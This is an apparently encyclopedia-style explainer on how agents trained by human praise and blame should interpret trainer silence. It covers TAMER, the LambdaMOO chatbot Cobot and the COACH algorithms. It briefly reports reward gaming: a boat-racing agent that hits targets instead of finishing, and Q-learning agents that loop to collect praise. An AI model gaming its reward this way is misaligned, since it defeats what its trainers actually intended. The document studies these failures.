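# Habituation of human trainers and the assumption that no feedback is good feedback

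## Training an agent with praise and blame, and what silence can mean

In interactive machine learning, a person called the trainer watches a learning agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, and responds to its behaviour while it learns. The trainer might press a "good" or "bad" key, say yes or no, or give a number. These responses are generally called evaluative feedback because they judge what the agent did without showing what it should have done. The method requires little of the trainer. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that people can judge tasks they could not perform, such as piloting a helicopter.

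Trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which people gave more and more feedback early in training and then far less. This happened in all four versions of the set-up, two of which were competitive. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, list the decline among the things a designer should plan for. An early example is Cobot, a chat agent whose users gave it less feedback even as it learned what they liked.

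A trainer who can praise or blame an agent is silent most of the time. The agent's designer must decide how the agent should interpret this silence. One option is to treat it as approval, which is the "no feedback is good feedback" assumption. Whether that is safe depends on why the trainer was silent, which the agent usually cannot find out.

### From programmed rewards to button presses

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, gave a robot the job of pushing a cup across a table to a marked spot at the edge without pushing it off. The task illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. A state is the agent's situation, here which of 48 squares the cup is on. An action is something the agent can do: push the cup one square north, south,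 east or west, or declare the job finished. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state ("on this square, push east"). The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. This robot got +100 for a cup on the spot, −125 for a cup on the floor and −1 for any other step, to discourage delay. As it learns, the agent shifts its policy towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run.

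Somebody has to choose the rewards, and they can lead to behavior that person didn't intend. The marked spot was right beside the edge of the table, where the robot could make its most heavily penalized mistake, so a robot that learned from the rewards alone would avoid the edge for a long time. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a worse case, in which a boat-racing agent never headed for the finish because hitting targets along the track scored higher.

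A human trainer offers a way around this. In the simplest design, the programmer replaces the reward function with the trainer's key presses, +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". Other designs add the trainer's number to the programmed reward. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested the assumption behind these designs, that reward from a person is compatible with ordinary reward, by having untrained people teach a simulated robot.

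A programmed reward follows a fixed rule and arrives on time, whereas a person reacts late, thinks ahead and can get bored. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a trainer who scolds the agent for a checkers move that loses no piece but will lead to trouble later. It also cites a simulated-kitchen study in which 15 of 18 people rewarded the agent for empty bowls or trays it had not yet touched, apparently to encourage what it was about to do.

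### TAMER

Knox and Stone built their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), around some of these differences. A TAMER agent predicts the feedback its trainer would give to each action in each state. At every time step, if the trainer has responded since the last one, the agent moves its prediction closer to the actual feedback. If it predicted 0.2 for pushing the cup east and the trainer pressed "good", worth 1, the gap is 0.8, and an agent that corrects a tenth of each gap now predicts 0.28. The agent then takes the available action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not add up future rewards, since the trainer is supposed to have already considered the action's later effects.

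If the trainer has not responded, the agent skips the update, which leaves its predictions, and therefore its policy, unchanged. Knox and Stone explain that the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have quit because they were satisfied with the result.

This happened in their own experiment, in which nine people trained agents to play Tetris. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, so most agents played with a frozen policy from the sixth. The agents had learned quickly, clearing an average of about 66 lines by the third game, but programs that practised for thousands of games cleared hundreds of thousands. The trainers who stopped mostly explained that they did not think they could train the agent to play any better, which does not mean they thought it played well. An agent that tried to learn from silence would need to distinguish between these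 two judgments, though TAMER does not.

### Four readings of a silent step

Skipping the step is one of four things an agent can do with it.

When the trainer stays silent, the agent can record a reward of zero. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing*, call this the natural way to fit a missing response into reinforcement learning, but they show that zero is ambiguous. It is higher than the −1 for blame, so perhaps the agent should repeat the action, but lower than the +1 for praise, so perhaps it should try something else.

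An agent can treat a step without feedback as no data, as TAMER and policy shaping do. Policy shaping is a family of methods that treat feedback as a judgment of an action rather than as a reward to collect. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes these methods as assuming that an action without feedback carries no information about what the trainer wants.

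An agent can treat silence after a step as approval. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) call this "no news is good news" in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), much of the work on agents that learn from brain signals makes the same assumption. Those systems detect the brain's response to a perceived error and assume that all is well when they detect none.

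Or it can count the step as disapproval. This sounds perverse until one thinks of dog training, which is the example Loftin and colleagues use. A trainer who hands out treats for good behaviour and never punishes is telling the dog something by keeping the treat in the pocket. With a trainer who only ever scolds, the same silence would mean that the dog got it right. (A trainer's habit in this respect is a training strategy.)

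How an agent interprets silence can change what it does, as this invented example shows. A kitchen robot puts away nine clean cups. It puts four on the shelf, and the trainer praises the first and is silent about the other three. It puts three on the draining rack, and the trainer, who is unsure about the rack, says "good", "bad" and "good". It puts two in a drawer, and the trainer is silent both times. The robot scores each place by its average feedback and will put the next cup wherever the score is highest.

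| Silence counts as | Shelf | Rack | Drawer | Next cup goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a reward of zero | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 | on the rack |
| no data | 1 | 0.33 | no score | on the shelf |
| approval | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | on the shelf or in the drawer |
| disapproval | −0.5 | 0.33 | −1 | on the rack |

If the agent treats silence as zero reward, it rates the rack above the shelf only because the trainer stopped praising the shelf. Each further silence moves the shelf's value closer to zero but never below it, whereas an agent that treats silence as disapproval would already have marked the shelf as a mistake.

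The robot cannot see why the trainer was silent. The trainer wanted the cups on the shelf all along and stopped saying so once the matter seemed settled. While the robot was filling the drawer, the trainer was on the telephone in the next room. The silence therefore meant approval of the shelf but not of the drawer. Treating silence as no data does no harm here, but only because the trainer pressed a key once to praise the first cup. Without that praise, the robot would have no score for the shelf, even after four correct placements in front of a contented trainer.

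### Why trainers go quiet

Habituation has a stricter meaning in psychology than in everyday speech. In *Habituation to pain*, van der Miesen, Joosten and colleagues (2023) quote the definition from a 2009 revision, which is a decline in a behavioural response caused by repeated stimulation rather than by tired senses or muscles. The response can recover over time.

To rule out tiredness as the reason a response fades, experimenters change something and see whether the response comes back. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes rats that had learned to switch on a light at the front of their chamber. They responded less and less during the first half hour. When the experimenters moved the light to the rear, responding rose above its baseline, so the rats could not simply have been worn out. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning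 Mutations* reports a similar test with fruit flies, which jump at a smell but gradually stop when it is repeated. Shaking the flies violently restored the jump at once. This sudden recovery is called dishabituation.

With a human trainer, the repeated stimulus is the agent's familiar behaviour and the fading response is the key press. A trainer who has habituated responds "good" to the first cup the robot puts on the shelf and does not react to the fortieth. The robot would receive the same silence if the trainer had looked at the fortieth cup and was satisfied, or was tired, bored or out of the room. A tired trainer may also let a new mistake pass. Knox and colleagues suggest that the range of behaviour a trainer will accept may widen as the training gets dull.

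Silence is evidence that the robot is behaving well only if the trainer is satisfied. The test used on rats only partly helps identify satisfaction. If a quiet trainer responds again when the robot does something new, the trainer was neither exhausted nor absent, but may have been either satisfied or habituated, since a satisfied trainer would also object to a new mistake. A better test would be to repeat an old mistake that the trainer used to correct. A satisfied trainer should still correct it, while one who has grown used to it may not. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* reports counts of key presses over time, which cannot show which of these explains the silence.

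Knox and colleagues conjectured, but had not tested, that silence after a once-praised action can instead mean that the action is no longer good enough. They imagine teaching a dog to jump and touch a coloured circle on a wall. At first the owner rewards the dog for merely approaching the wall. Later the owner rewards approaching less and gives larger rewards for touching the wall, then for touching it higher up. Silence could have this meaning if people train agents the same way.

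### When silence is good evidence

The "no feedback is good feedback" assumption is that an action counts as approved if the trainer could have responded to it but did not. This is sound when the trainer was watching, could have recognised an error, and would have objected on recognising one. Under these conditions an error always draws an objection, so silence means there was no error, at least by the trainer's standards.

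Treating silence as approval can fail simply because the agent acts too fast. Knox and Stone also had people train a simulated car that chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed that nobody can respond in under 200 milliseconds. At that pace, an agent that applied the rule to every step would record several approvals while the trainer was still reaching for the "bad" key.

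Kessler Faulkner and colleagues studied a cup-pushing robot that behaves differently depending on whether a person is paying attention, which they define as observing the robot and staying aware of what it does. When someone is paying attention, the robot uses about half its moves to try actions that person has not yet seen. Otherwise, it keeps to actions that have already received more praise than blame, if there are any. In simulation, when the trainer paid attention for only two ten-episode sessions in a hundred episodes, this robot collected 44% more reward than one that ignored attention. With constant attention, the advantage fell to 6%. In a laboratory trial with real people, the difference between the two versions over twenty episodes could be explained by chance. The experimenters also fixed the periods of attention in advance, so the robot did not have to work out whether anyone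 was watching, as a robot in a home would.

A designer can ask trainers to object to mistakes. Cederborg and colleagues told some participants that the agent would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and that they should press the "bad" key whenever it could have done better. With brain signals, the person does not have to decide to press anything, but must still be looking at the agent and able to recognize a mistake on sight.

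In practice, a trainer will watch the agent, recognise its errors and object to them most of the time at best. If a trainer watches nine in ten actions, recognises nine in ten of the errors among them, and objects to nine in ten of those, 27% of all errors still pass in silence. If the same trainer watches only half the time, the figure rises to about 60%. If that trainer also praises nine in ten of the correct actions they see, 55% of all correct actions meet with silence. Silence is then slightly more common after errors than after correct actions, so an agent that treats it as approval draws the wrong conclusion from the trainer's inattention.

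Such wrong conclusions are slow to undo. Suppose the kitchen robot counts silence as approval and puts ten cups in the drawer while the trainer is on the telephone. The trainer returns, sees the eleventh go in and presses "bad". The drawer now scores below the shelf, with which it had been tied, but its score of 0.82 is still far above that of the rack, which the trainer has actually praised twice. If the shelf is full, the robot will therefore put the next cup in the drawer. It would take five corrections to lower the drawer's score to the rack's. If the robot had ignored the ten silences, the first correction would have put the drawer at −1.

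## Cobot, whose users stopped rewarding it once it pleased them

Unlike the kitchen robot, which is invented, Cobot was a real program, and in 2000 it had to learn from people who came and went as they pleased. Cobot was a character in LambdaMOO, an online community that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. LambdaMOO was a mansion described entirely in text, where users typed to move between rooms, talk to whoever was there and act out gestures such as comforting or poking one another. Cobot logged in as a person would and spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty people. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count Cobot among the first reinforcement learners with a human in the loop.

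At first Cobot only responded to people. It kept count of who did what to whom, and users could ask it who their closest companions were or who behaved most like them. It could also converse, in a limited way, by quoting documents its designers had given it. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that for much of its time there, users interacted with Cobot more than with any other character, human or artificial. On 10 May 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let Cobot start acting unprompted and learning from people's reactions, and they logged the results until 10 October (*Cobot*).

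Cobot chose among nine actions. It could do nothing, say it wanted to discuss sports or politics, quote a sentence from the sports or political pages of the *Boston Globe*, remark on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet"), or introduce two users it had never seen interact. The last two actions were roll calls, a LambdaMOO game in which somebody calls out a phrase, such as "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who feels the same joins in. Cobot took its phrases from recent conversation, using a noun for one kind of roll call and a verb phrase for the other.

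### Rewards, punishments, hugs and spankings

Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" to send Cobot a positive or negative number. Users had been hugging and spanking Cobot since long before it could learn from this, so the designers counted such gestures too, as weaker signals. Cobot credited all feedback to the last action it had taken on its own, such as a roll call or a headline. It took these actions only every few minutes, to avoid annoying people, so users had plenty of time to respond. But Cobot also still answered anyone who spoke to it, and these answers didn't count as actions, so a user who rewarded a witty answer was actually rewarding the action before it.

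Cobot also gave earlier actions some of the credit. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, learned from Isbell that Cobot's discount factor was 0.7, so a reward counted for 70% of its value one action back and 49% two actions back. Designers who program the reward themselves rarely set this factor below 0.9, so Cobot was short-sighted by the usual standards, though less so than a TAMER agent.

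Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and acted on a blend of the policies of the users in the room. Isbell and colleagues correctly expected that a few enthusiasts would do much of the training, and they did not want those people to control Cobot's behavior in the Living Room. For the blending method, they cite Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. Shelton's example is a home entertainment system that each resident rewards by turning a dial. A resident who habitually turns it twice as far as the others should not get twice the control over the television, so Shelton gives everyone present an equal vote and excludes anyone absent.

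Unlike the kitchen robot, whose trainer was on the telephone next door, an agent built this way can detect who is in the room, but not whether they are paying attention. One regular, User B, seemed to respond differently when friends were around, and Isbell and colleagues speculate that B tended to ignore Cobot at those times.

### Five months of feedback

Cobot took 63,123 actions in the five months, or about one every three and a half minutes. Only 3,171 of them, 5%, drew a reward or punishment from anybody. (One of the nine actions was to do nothing, which can't have invited much comment.)

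The feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer. With nine kinds of action to judge, that is at most about two responses per kind on average. The policies Cobot learned for the great majority of its users were close to picking at random, so these people did not fall silent because Cobot had mastered their tastes. Isbell and colleagues had worried that users would lose interest in training if they could not see its effect, and a casual user with one vote among twenty in a crowded room would have had trouble seeing it.

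Fifteen users responded to 50 actions or more. The most active, whom the paper calls User M, responded to 594, nearly a fifth of all the actions that drew any feedback. M loved roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 for random choice. Isbell and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each policy spread its choices. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and about 2.2 when all nine are equally likely. M's policy had an entropy of 0.03, so nearly all the probability must have gone to one of the two kinds of roll call.

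User S responded to only 69 actions, but S's feedback added up to about 1.5 per action, compared with about 1.0 for M, so S must sometimes have rewarded or punished the same action more than once. S liked remarks about the state of the room. Cobot's policy for S chose them with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 at random, but the policy's entropy was 1.93, so the preference was moderate.

Cobot had clearly learned from M and S. Isbell and colleagues ranked the nine actions by the rewards M had given them and by their probability in the policy learned for M, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. The result for S was similar. Cobot also changed its behaviour when either user was in the room, and returned to a more even mixture of actions when they left. Yet both users gave it feedback less often as the months went by.

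### Why the average reward fell

Cobot's average reward fell over time, whereas a rising average reward is the standard evidence that a reinforcement learner is working.

If the reward came from a program, a falling average would mean that the agent was getting worse, because a program rewards the hundredth correct action as much as the first. With a human trainer, the average also depends on how often the person responds. Suppose that M likes only roll calls and never punishes anything. At the start, when Cobot picks at random, 22 of every 100 actions are roll calls, and M rewards every one, for an average of 0.22. Later, 99 of every 100 actions are roll calls, but M rewards only one in ten of them, so the average drops to about 0.10. Cobot now does what M wants four and a half times as often but receives less than half as much reward. The 22 and 99 in 100 are real figures, and the other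 numbers are invented. The average falls below its starting value if M rewards fewer than two in nine of the later roll calls.

According to a caption in the 2006 paper, the plot covers only actions that received feedback, but only 3,171 actions did, and the axis runs to 60,000. The averages must therefore include actions that received no feedback, each scored as zero. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was an inadequate and perhaps inappropriate measure for an agent like Cobot.

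They instead compared the learned policy with the rewards people had given. This is a good way to check whether Cobot learned what its users told it, but a weak test of whether they still wanted it. If M had grown sick of roll calls in August and stopped giving feedback on them, M's average reward for roll calls would have stayed above the average for everything else, and the comparison would have come out just as well.

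### Bored users and satisfied ones

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. The first is that users' preferences kept changing as Cobot tried to learn them. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a feature that had delighted them could end up irritating them. The second is that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it for getting things right or to punish it for the occasional mistake.

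The logs rule out one version of the first explanation, that people turned against Cobot and began punishing it where they had once rewarded it. Isbell and colleagues plotted both the total reward, in which a punishment cancels a reward, and the absolute reward, which adds up all feedback of either kind. Suppose a user rewards ten actions in a hundred, then stops liking five of them. If the user punishes those five, the total falls from 0.10 to zero while the absolute figure stays at 0.10. If the user stops responding to them, both figures fall to 0.05. Cobot's total and absolute reward both declined, across all users and for M and S individually, so people were giving it less feedback, whether or not they still liked it.

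There is some reason to think that other users were bored or annoyed and didn't say so. When Cobot first offered its social statistics, the share of Living Room activity aimed at it rose from 3 events per thousand to more than 50. Later features also set off bursts of interest, which then levelled off, though at a higher level than before. User O seemed to dislike roll calls especially after there had been a lot of them, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. Irritated users also had a better option than typing "punish", because they could gag an object, which hid everything it wrote from them. The Living Room also contained a Cockatoo, a virtual bird that repeated things it had overheard, and users mostly interacted with it by gagging it. A user who had gagged Cobot would look the same in the feedback logs as a contented one.

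*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), the designers' first write-up, describes a plan to add new actions to keep Cobot "fresh and interesting" so that users would not get bored. The new actions could also have tested for dishabituation, like moving the rats' light. However, the 2006 account covers the same five months and reports no such test.

The evidence for the second explanation comes from M and S. Isbell and colleagues call it strong. It shows that feedback can fall while an agent is learning what someone likes, which makes satisfaction a natural guess. But it covers only two people, and it would look the same if M had tired of roll calls or of typing "reward" hundreds of times. M may also have spent less time in the Living Room, and the paper does not report how much time either user spent there each month.

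Later researchers have found the guess about satisfaction plausible but have not confirmed it. Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, mostly expected people training a Tetris program to give much less feedback once it was playing reasonably well. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite Cobot among several cases in which feedback declined. They think this may happen because people judge each action against what the agent already does, but add that the trainers may simply have been tired.

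The satisfaction explanation, if right, still counts against the assumption that no feedback is good feedback. If contented users do not bother to punish an occasional mistake, their silence means that they are happy with Cobot in general, not that they liked what it just did. An agent that took each silence as approval of its latest action would treat these unpunished mistakes as approved, and it would do so more often the happier its users were. This also weakens the test suggested earlier, in which the agent repeats an old mistake to see whether the trainer objects, because M might well have let one unwanted headline pass.

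### How silence wears away praise

A falling average does no harm on a graph. It matters more if the agent uses the average to decide what to do.

A hypothetical agent much simpler than Cobot scores each action by its average reward, counts silence as zero and usually picks the action with the highest score. A user rewards its first five roll calls and then, happy with them, ignores the next fifteen, so the roll call scores 5 divided by 20, or 0.25. The agent occasionally tries other actions, and it has quoted two sports headlines. Just after one of them, it answered a question well, and the user, who has no interest in sports, typed "reward". The agent credited the reward to the headline, so quoting sports headlines scores 1 divided by 2, or 0.5, and the agent switches to that.

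The roll call had already fallen below 0.5 the sixth time users gave it no feedback. Each further time they gave none, it became easier for a barely tested action to overtake it with a single lucky reward.

A user who is still watching can easily correct this, because one punishment lowers the headline's score to zero and the agent goes back to roll calls. If nobody responds, the agent tries two more headlines, which lowers their score to 0.25, the same as the roll call's. After that it keeps picking the action with the higher score, and since each silence lowers the score of the action just taken, the two scores stay roughly equal. For as long as the silence lasts, the agent shows about one headline for every five roll calls, even though the user rewarded a headline only once, by accident.

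Ignoring the silences would stop the average reward from falling but would not quite solve the problem. The roll call would average 1 from five rewards out of five, but the headline would also average 1 from one out of one. To prefer the roll call, the agent would also have to treat five rewards as better evidence than one. Counting silence as approval produces the same tie. Loftin and colleagues later tested learners that score silence as zero by having people train a virtual dog.

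Cobot chose actions using a set of weights for each user, rather than by comparing averages like these. The weights made each action more or less likely, and Cobot adjusted them with a more elaborate method. However that method treated M's silences, roll calls still had a probability of 0.99 in the policy Cobot learned for M.

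## How COACH learns from praise that fades as the agent improves

Cobot's designers could not rely on rewards to measure its success, because the rewards declined over time. MacGlashan and colleagues think algorithms should account for such a decline, because trainers praise an action when it is an improvement but give it little praise once it is routine. They call such feedback policy-dependent. In 2017 they published Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), an algorithm designed to learn from it.

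TAMER and most other earlier methods assume that a trainer's feedback depends only on the action and the situation. Tired trainers also give less feedback, so MacGlashan and colleagues looked for cases where some trainers praised a step that others criticized, which tiredness could not explain.

### One step, three histories

They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the trainer set a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (reward), with "Do Nothing" at zero.

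The experimenters had scripted the dog's moves. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Each trainer watched three runs. In the first two, the dog was bad for one group, alright for another and good for the third. In the last run, every dog was alright, so all the trainers judged the same first step.

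Trainers whose dog had been bad gave that step 9.8 on average, with a median of 24. Those whose dog had been alright all along gave it −18.3 on average, and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 conceptual framework, lists dependence on the agent's current policy as a general property of feedback.

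The study shows that a dog's history can change whether the feedback is positive or negative. It does not show that praise fades, since each trainer saw only three short runs and was asked to respond on the slider every time.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had already observed fading praise in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. Their 37 participants trained a scripted dog that improved over several "game days". Rewards for correct steps shrank but stayed positive, and the researchers suggest that some teachers were trying to wean the dog off them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) report a longer version in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. In that version, 41 people watched the dog perform perfectly for seven days in a row. On a scale from −1 to 1, the reward for a correct step fell by about 0.05 a day and was still about 0.4 at the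 end. Boredom could account for some of that decline, but the trainers were clearly following the dog's progress, because their ratings of its ability correlated at 0.93 with its true ability.

### The advantage of an action

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with a quantity called the advantage. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its present policy afterwards. The advantage is this value minus the average value of the actions the policy might choose, weighted by how often it chooses them:

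advantage = value of the action − average value under the present policy

Suppose the kitchen robot chooses between the shelf, worth 10, and the draining rack, worth 4. If it picks each half the time, the average is 7, so the shelf has an advantage of 3. The shelf remains worth 10, but its advantage shrinks as the robot learns to choose it.

| Robot chooses the shelf | Average value | Advantage of the shelf | Advantage of the rack |
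|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 4.06 | 5.94 | −0.06 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | −3 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 0.6 | −5.4 |
| 99% | 9.94 | 0.06 | −5.94 |

A trainer who gave feedback in proportion to the advantage would praise the shelf less and less, and would object more strongly to each lapse. This trainer's average feedback would be zero at every stage, because praise and blame would cancel exactly, so it couldn't be used to measure progress. In the case of Cobot's contented users, by contrast, the guess is that they stopped punishing occasional mistakes as well.

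The top row is awkward for the theory. A robot that nearly always uses the rack gets almost no blame for it, since the rack is no worse than its usual behaviour. Trainers would therefore give almost no feedback on a settled bad habit, just as they would on a settled good one. Real trainers seem to be stricter. The dog that had been alright all along was behaving as usual, so its step had an advantage of about zero, yet people gave it −18.3. They were apparently comparing the dog with what they wanted as well as with its past. Praise for the perfect dog also didn't reach zero in the time Ho and colleagues allowed.

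MacGlashan and colleagues connect the advantage to three ways of giving feedback that behaviour analysts teach to trainers:

- Diminishing returns means praising a good action less as the learner adopts it. This saves the trainer effort, and there is no need to declare the training finished.
- Differential feedback means matching the size of the response to the size of the improvement or lapse, which directs the learner to what matters most.
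- Policy shaping means praising an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punishing it later. (The learning methods called policy shaping are unrelated.)

In the kitchen, if the robot usually puts cups in the drawer, worth 0, putting them on the rack instead has an advantage of about 4. Once it usually puts them on the shelf, using the rack has an advantage of about −6. The dog owner from earlier makes a milder version of this change when they stop rewarding the dog for merely approaching the wall.

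### From feedback to a new policy

In an actor-critic algorithm, one component, the actor, chooses the actions, and another, the critic, estimates whether each turned out better or worse than expected. COACH has no critic component. The trainer's feedback does that job directly, and the algorithm goes through the same cycle at each step:

1. The agent picks an action at random, using the probabilities in its policy.
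2. It calculates how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would alter the probability of that action, and divides the result by the probability. The division keeps common actions from gaining merely because the agent takes them more often.
3. It multiplies the result by the trainer's feedback and by a small learning rate, and adds the product to the parameters.

COACH updates the policy's parameters θ by Δθ = α × f × ∇π / π, where α is the learning rate, f is the feedback and π is the probability of the chosen action. Praise makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. If the trainer says nothing, f is zero and the policy doesn't change.

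Suppose the kitchen robot keeps one preference score for the shelf and one for the rack. The scores start equal, and the learning rate is 0.05. The robot chooses the shelf, and the trainer gives feedback of 3, which is the advantage of that choice. The shelf's score rises by 0.075 and the rack's falls by the same amount, so the probability of choosing the shelf goes from 50% to 53.7%.

When the robot has a 90% probability of choosing the shelf, praise of 0.6 for the shelf raises that probability only to 90.05%, whereas blame of −5.4 for the rack raises it to 93.6%. The robot can now do without the praise, but it still needs the corrections. If the trainer leaves now, the robot will keep putting one cup in ten on the rack.

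MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals, on average, the action's value minus an amount that is the same for every action in that situation. The advantage meets this condition. In practice, the trainer has to estimate the policy by watching the agent.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can go wrong when trainers use other kinds of feedback. It leaves out the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts, so it can lead the agent to pursue a large distant reward when a smaller one close by would be better. Their variant, E-COACH, corrects this, and they prove that it converges whether the trainer gives advantages, ordinary rewards, or 1 for a correct action and 0 for anything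 else. A trainer who gives only 1 or 0 is silent after every mistake, but the agent can still learn from the praise alone.

### Against Q-learning and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, under three kinds of simulated feedback. The agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid while avoiding a row of forbidden squares. "Task" feedback was +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden square and 0 elsewhere. "Action" feedback added +1 for each correct step. "Improvement" feedback was the advantage itself, which combines all three teaching schemes, so the experiment did not test them separately. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

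| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | did well | could fail to learn | did poorly at first, reasonably once feedback also reached earlier actions |
| Action | did poorly | did best | did almost as well |
| Improvement | learned slowly; 14% of runs still poor after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | did best |

Q-learning did poorly with action feedback because it could collect praise forever by stepping back and forth instead of finishing. People do give feedback that rewards such loops. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that would have earned a dog a net reward for walking in a six-step loop. Fading praise made the loop less rewarding. When the dog walked it after seven perfect days, its average net reward was no longer distinguishable from zero.

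The comparison in the last row favours COACH because the simulated trainer calculated exact advantages, which no person could do. Q-learning's failures may also depend on the set-up. Shah and colleagues found that in a different grid, Q-learning did well with advantages, ordinary rewards and right-or-wrong feedback, while TAMER also had difficulty with advantages there.

MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to perform five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to send feedback of −1, +1 or +4. COACH learned each behaviour in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts, including going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer was one of the paper's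 authors and deliberately let praise fade, so the demonstration shows that COACH can learn from fading praise but not how often other people's praise would fade.

TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned. In one scenario, the trainer gave many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught the robot to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward.

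TAMER predicts how much feedback each action will receive, so weak praise can lower its prediction for the action being praised. Suppose it predicts 4 for staying and 3.8 for driving forward, and each reward moves the prediction a tenth of the way toward the reward's value. A single reward of 1 for staying lowers that prediction to 3.7, below the one for driving forward. COACH would have strengthened staying, because any positive feedback strengthens the action it follows.

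TAMER can unlearn a good action if the trainer gives smaller rewards over time, but not if the trainer gives the same reward less often, because TAMER skips steps without feedback. The version of TAMER in the grid simulation added up its feedback, so smaller rewards could not have caused its failures.

### What COACH does with a trainer who has left

COACH leaves its policy unchanged when the trainer is silent, whether the trainer is satisfied or absent. This is sensible in both cases, and the agent does not have to work out which one applies. When the kitchen robot counted silence as approval, putting ten cups in the drawer while the trainer was on the telephone strengthened its preference for the drawer. Under COACH, the same ten cups would not strengthen that preference.

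COACH's silence rule would keep an absent trainer from making matters worse, but the robot would also learn nothing from those ten cups. If it already tended to use the drawer, it would keep that tendency, and the silence would not prompt it to reconsider or ask.

A mistake that drew no feedback can also earn credit later. COACH keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, so that delayed feedback can reach the actions it was meant for. On the TurtleBot, a +1 gave about a fifth of full credit to an action taken one second earlier, while a +4 gave about 83% to an action taken a minute earlier. The +4 helped the trainer reward a long sequence at once, but it would also strengthen any error in the sequence that the trainer had missed.

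Old habits are also hard to correct with the basic update. Suppose the robot chooses the rack 99% of the time and the returning trainer responds to it with −6, the full difference between rack and shelf. The rack's probability falls only to 98.99%, because the size of the change depends on the other action's probability, here 1%. Praise of 5.94 when the robot makes a rare attempt at the shelf would lower the rack's probability to 98.2%, but the trainer would have to be watching at that moment. For the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that changes the preference scores more directly.

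### Deep COACH keeps learning during silence

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) applied COACH to the video game Minecraft and found that the original algorithm sometimes became so fixed on one action that no amount of feedback could change its behavior. Their version, Deep COACH, uses a neural network that learns from the images on the screen. It learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took fewer than a hundred responses from the trainer, given over 10 to 15 minutes.

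Deep COACH adds two processes that keep changing the policy while the trainer is silent. It stores each response with up to ten of the steps before it, and at every time step it learns again from 16 randomly chosen stored examples. It also pushes the policy towards more even action probabilities, so that a few new responses are enough to change the agent's behaviour.

So the policy can now change even when the trainer is silent. If a trainer gave 100 responses during the 500 steps of the patrol task, the algorithm would reuse each about 80 times on average. That spares the trainer a lot of repetition, but the algorithm would reuse a mistaken "good" in the same way.

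The trainers' feedback dropped almost to nothing as the agent improved. Late in training, the patrolling agent occasionally cut across the middle of the room. Arumugam and colleagues attribute these lapses to a few updates from stored examples, and further updates nearly always corrected them. A deep-network version of TAMER, however, sometimes forgot its task permanently. Both trainers helped write the paper, so, as with the TurtleBot, the decline in their feedback is weak evidence about how ordinary users behave.

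### When the trainer changes and the agent does not

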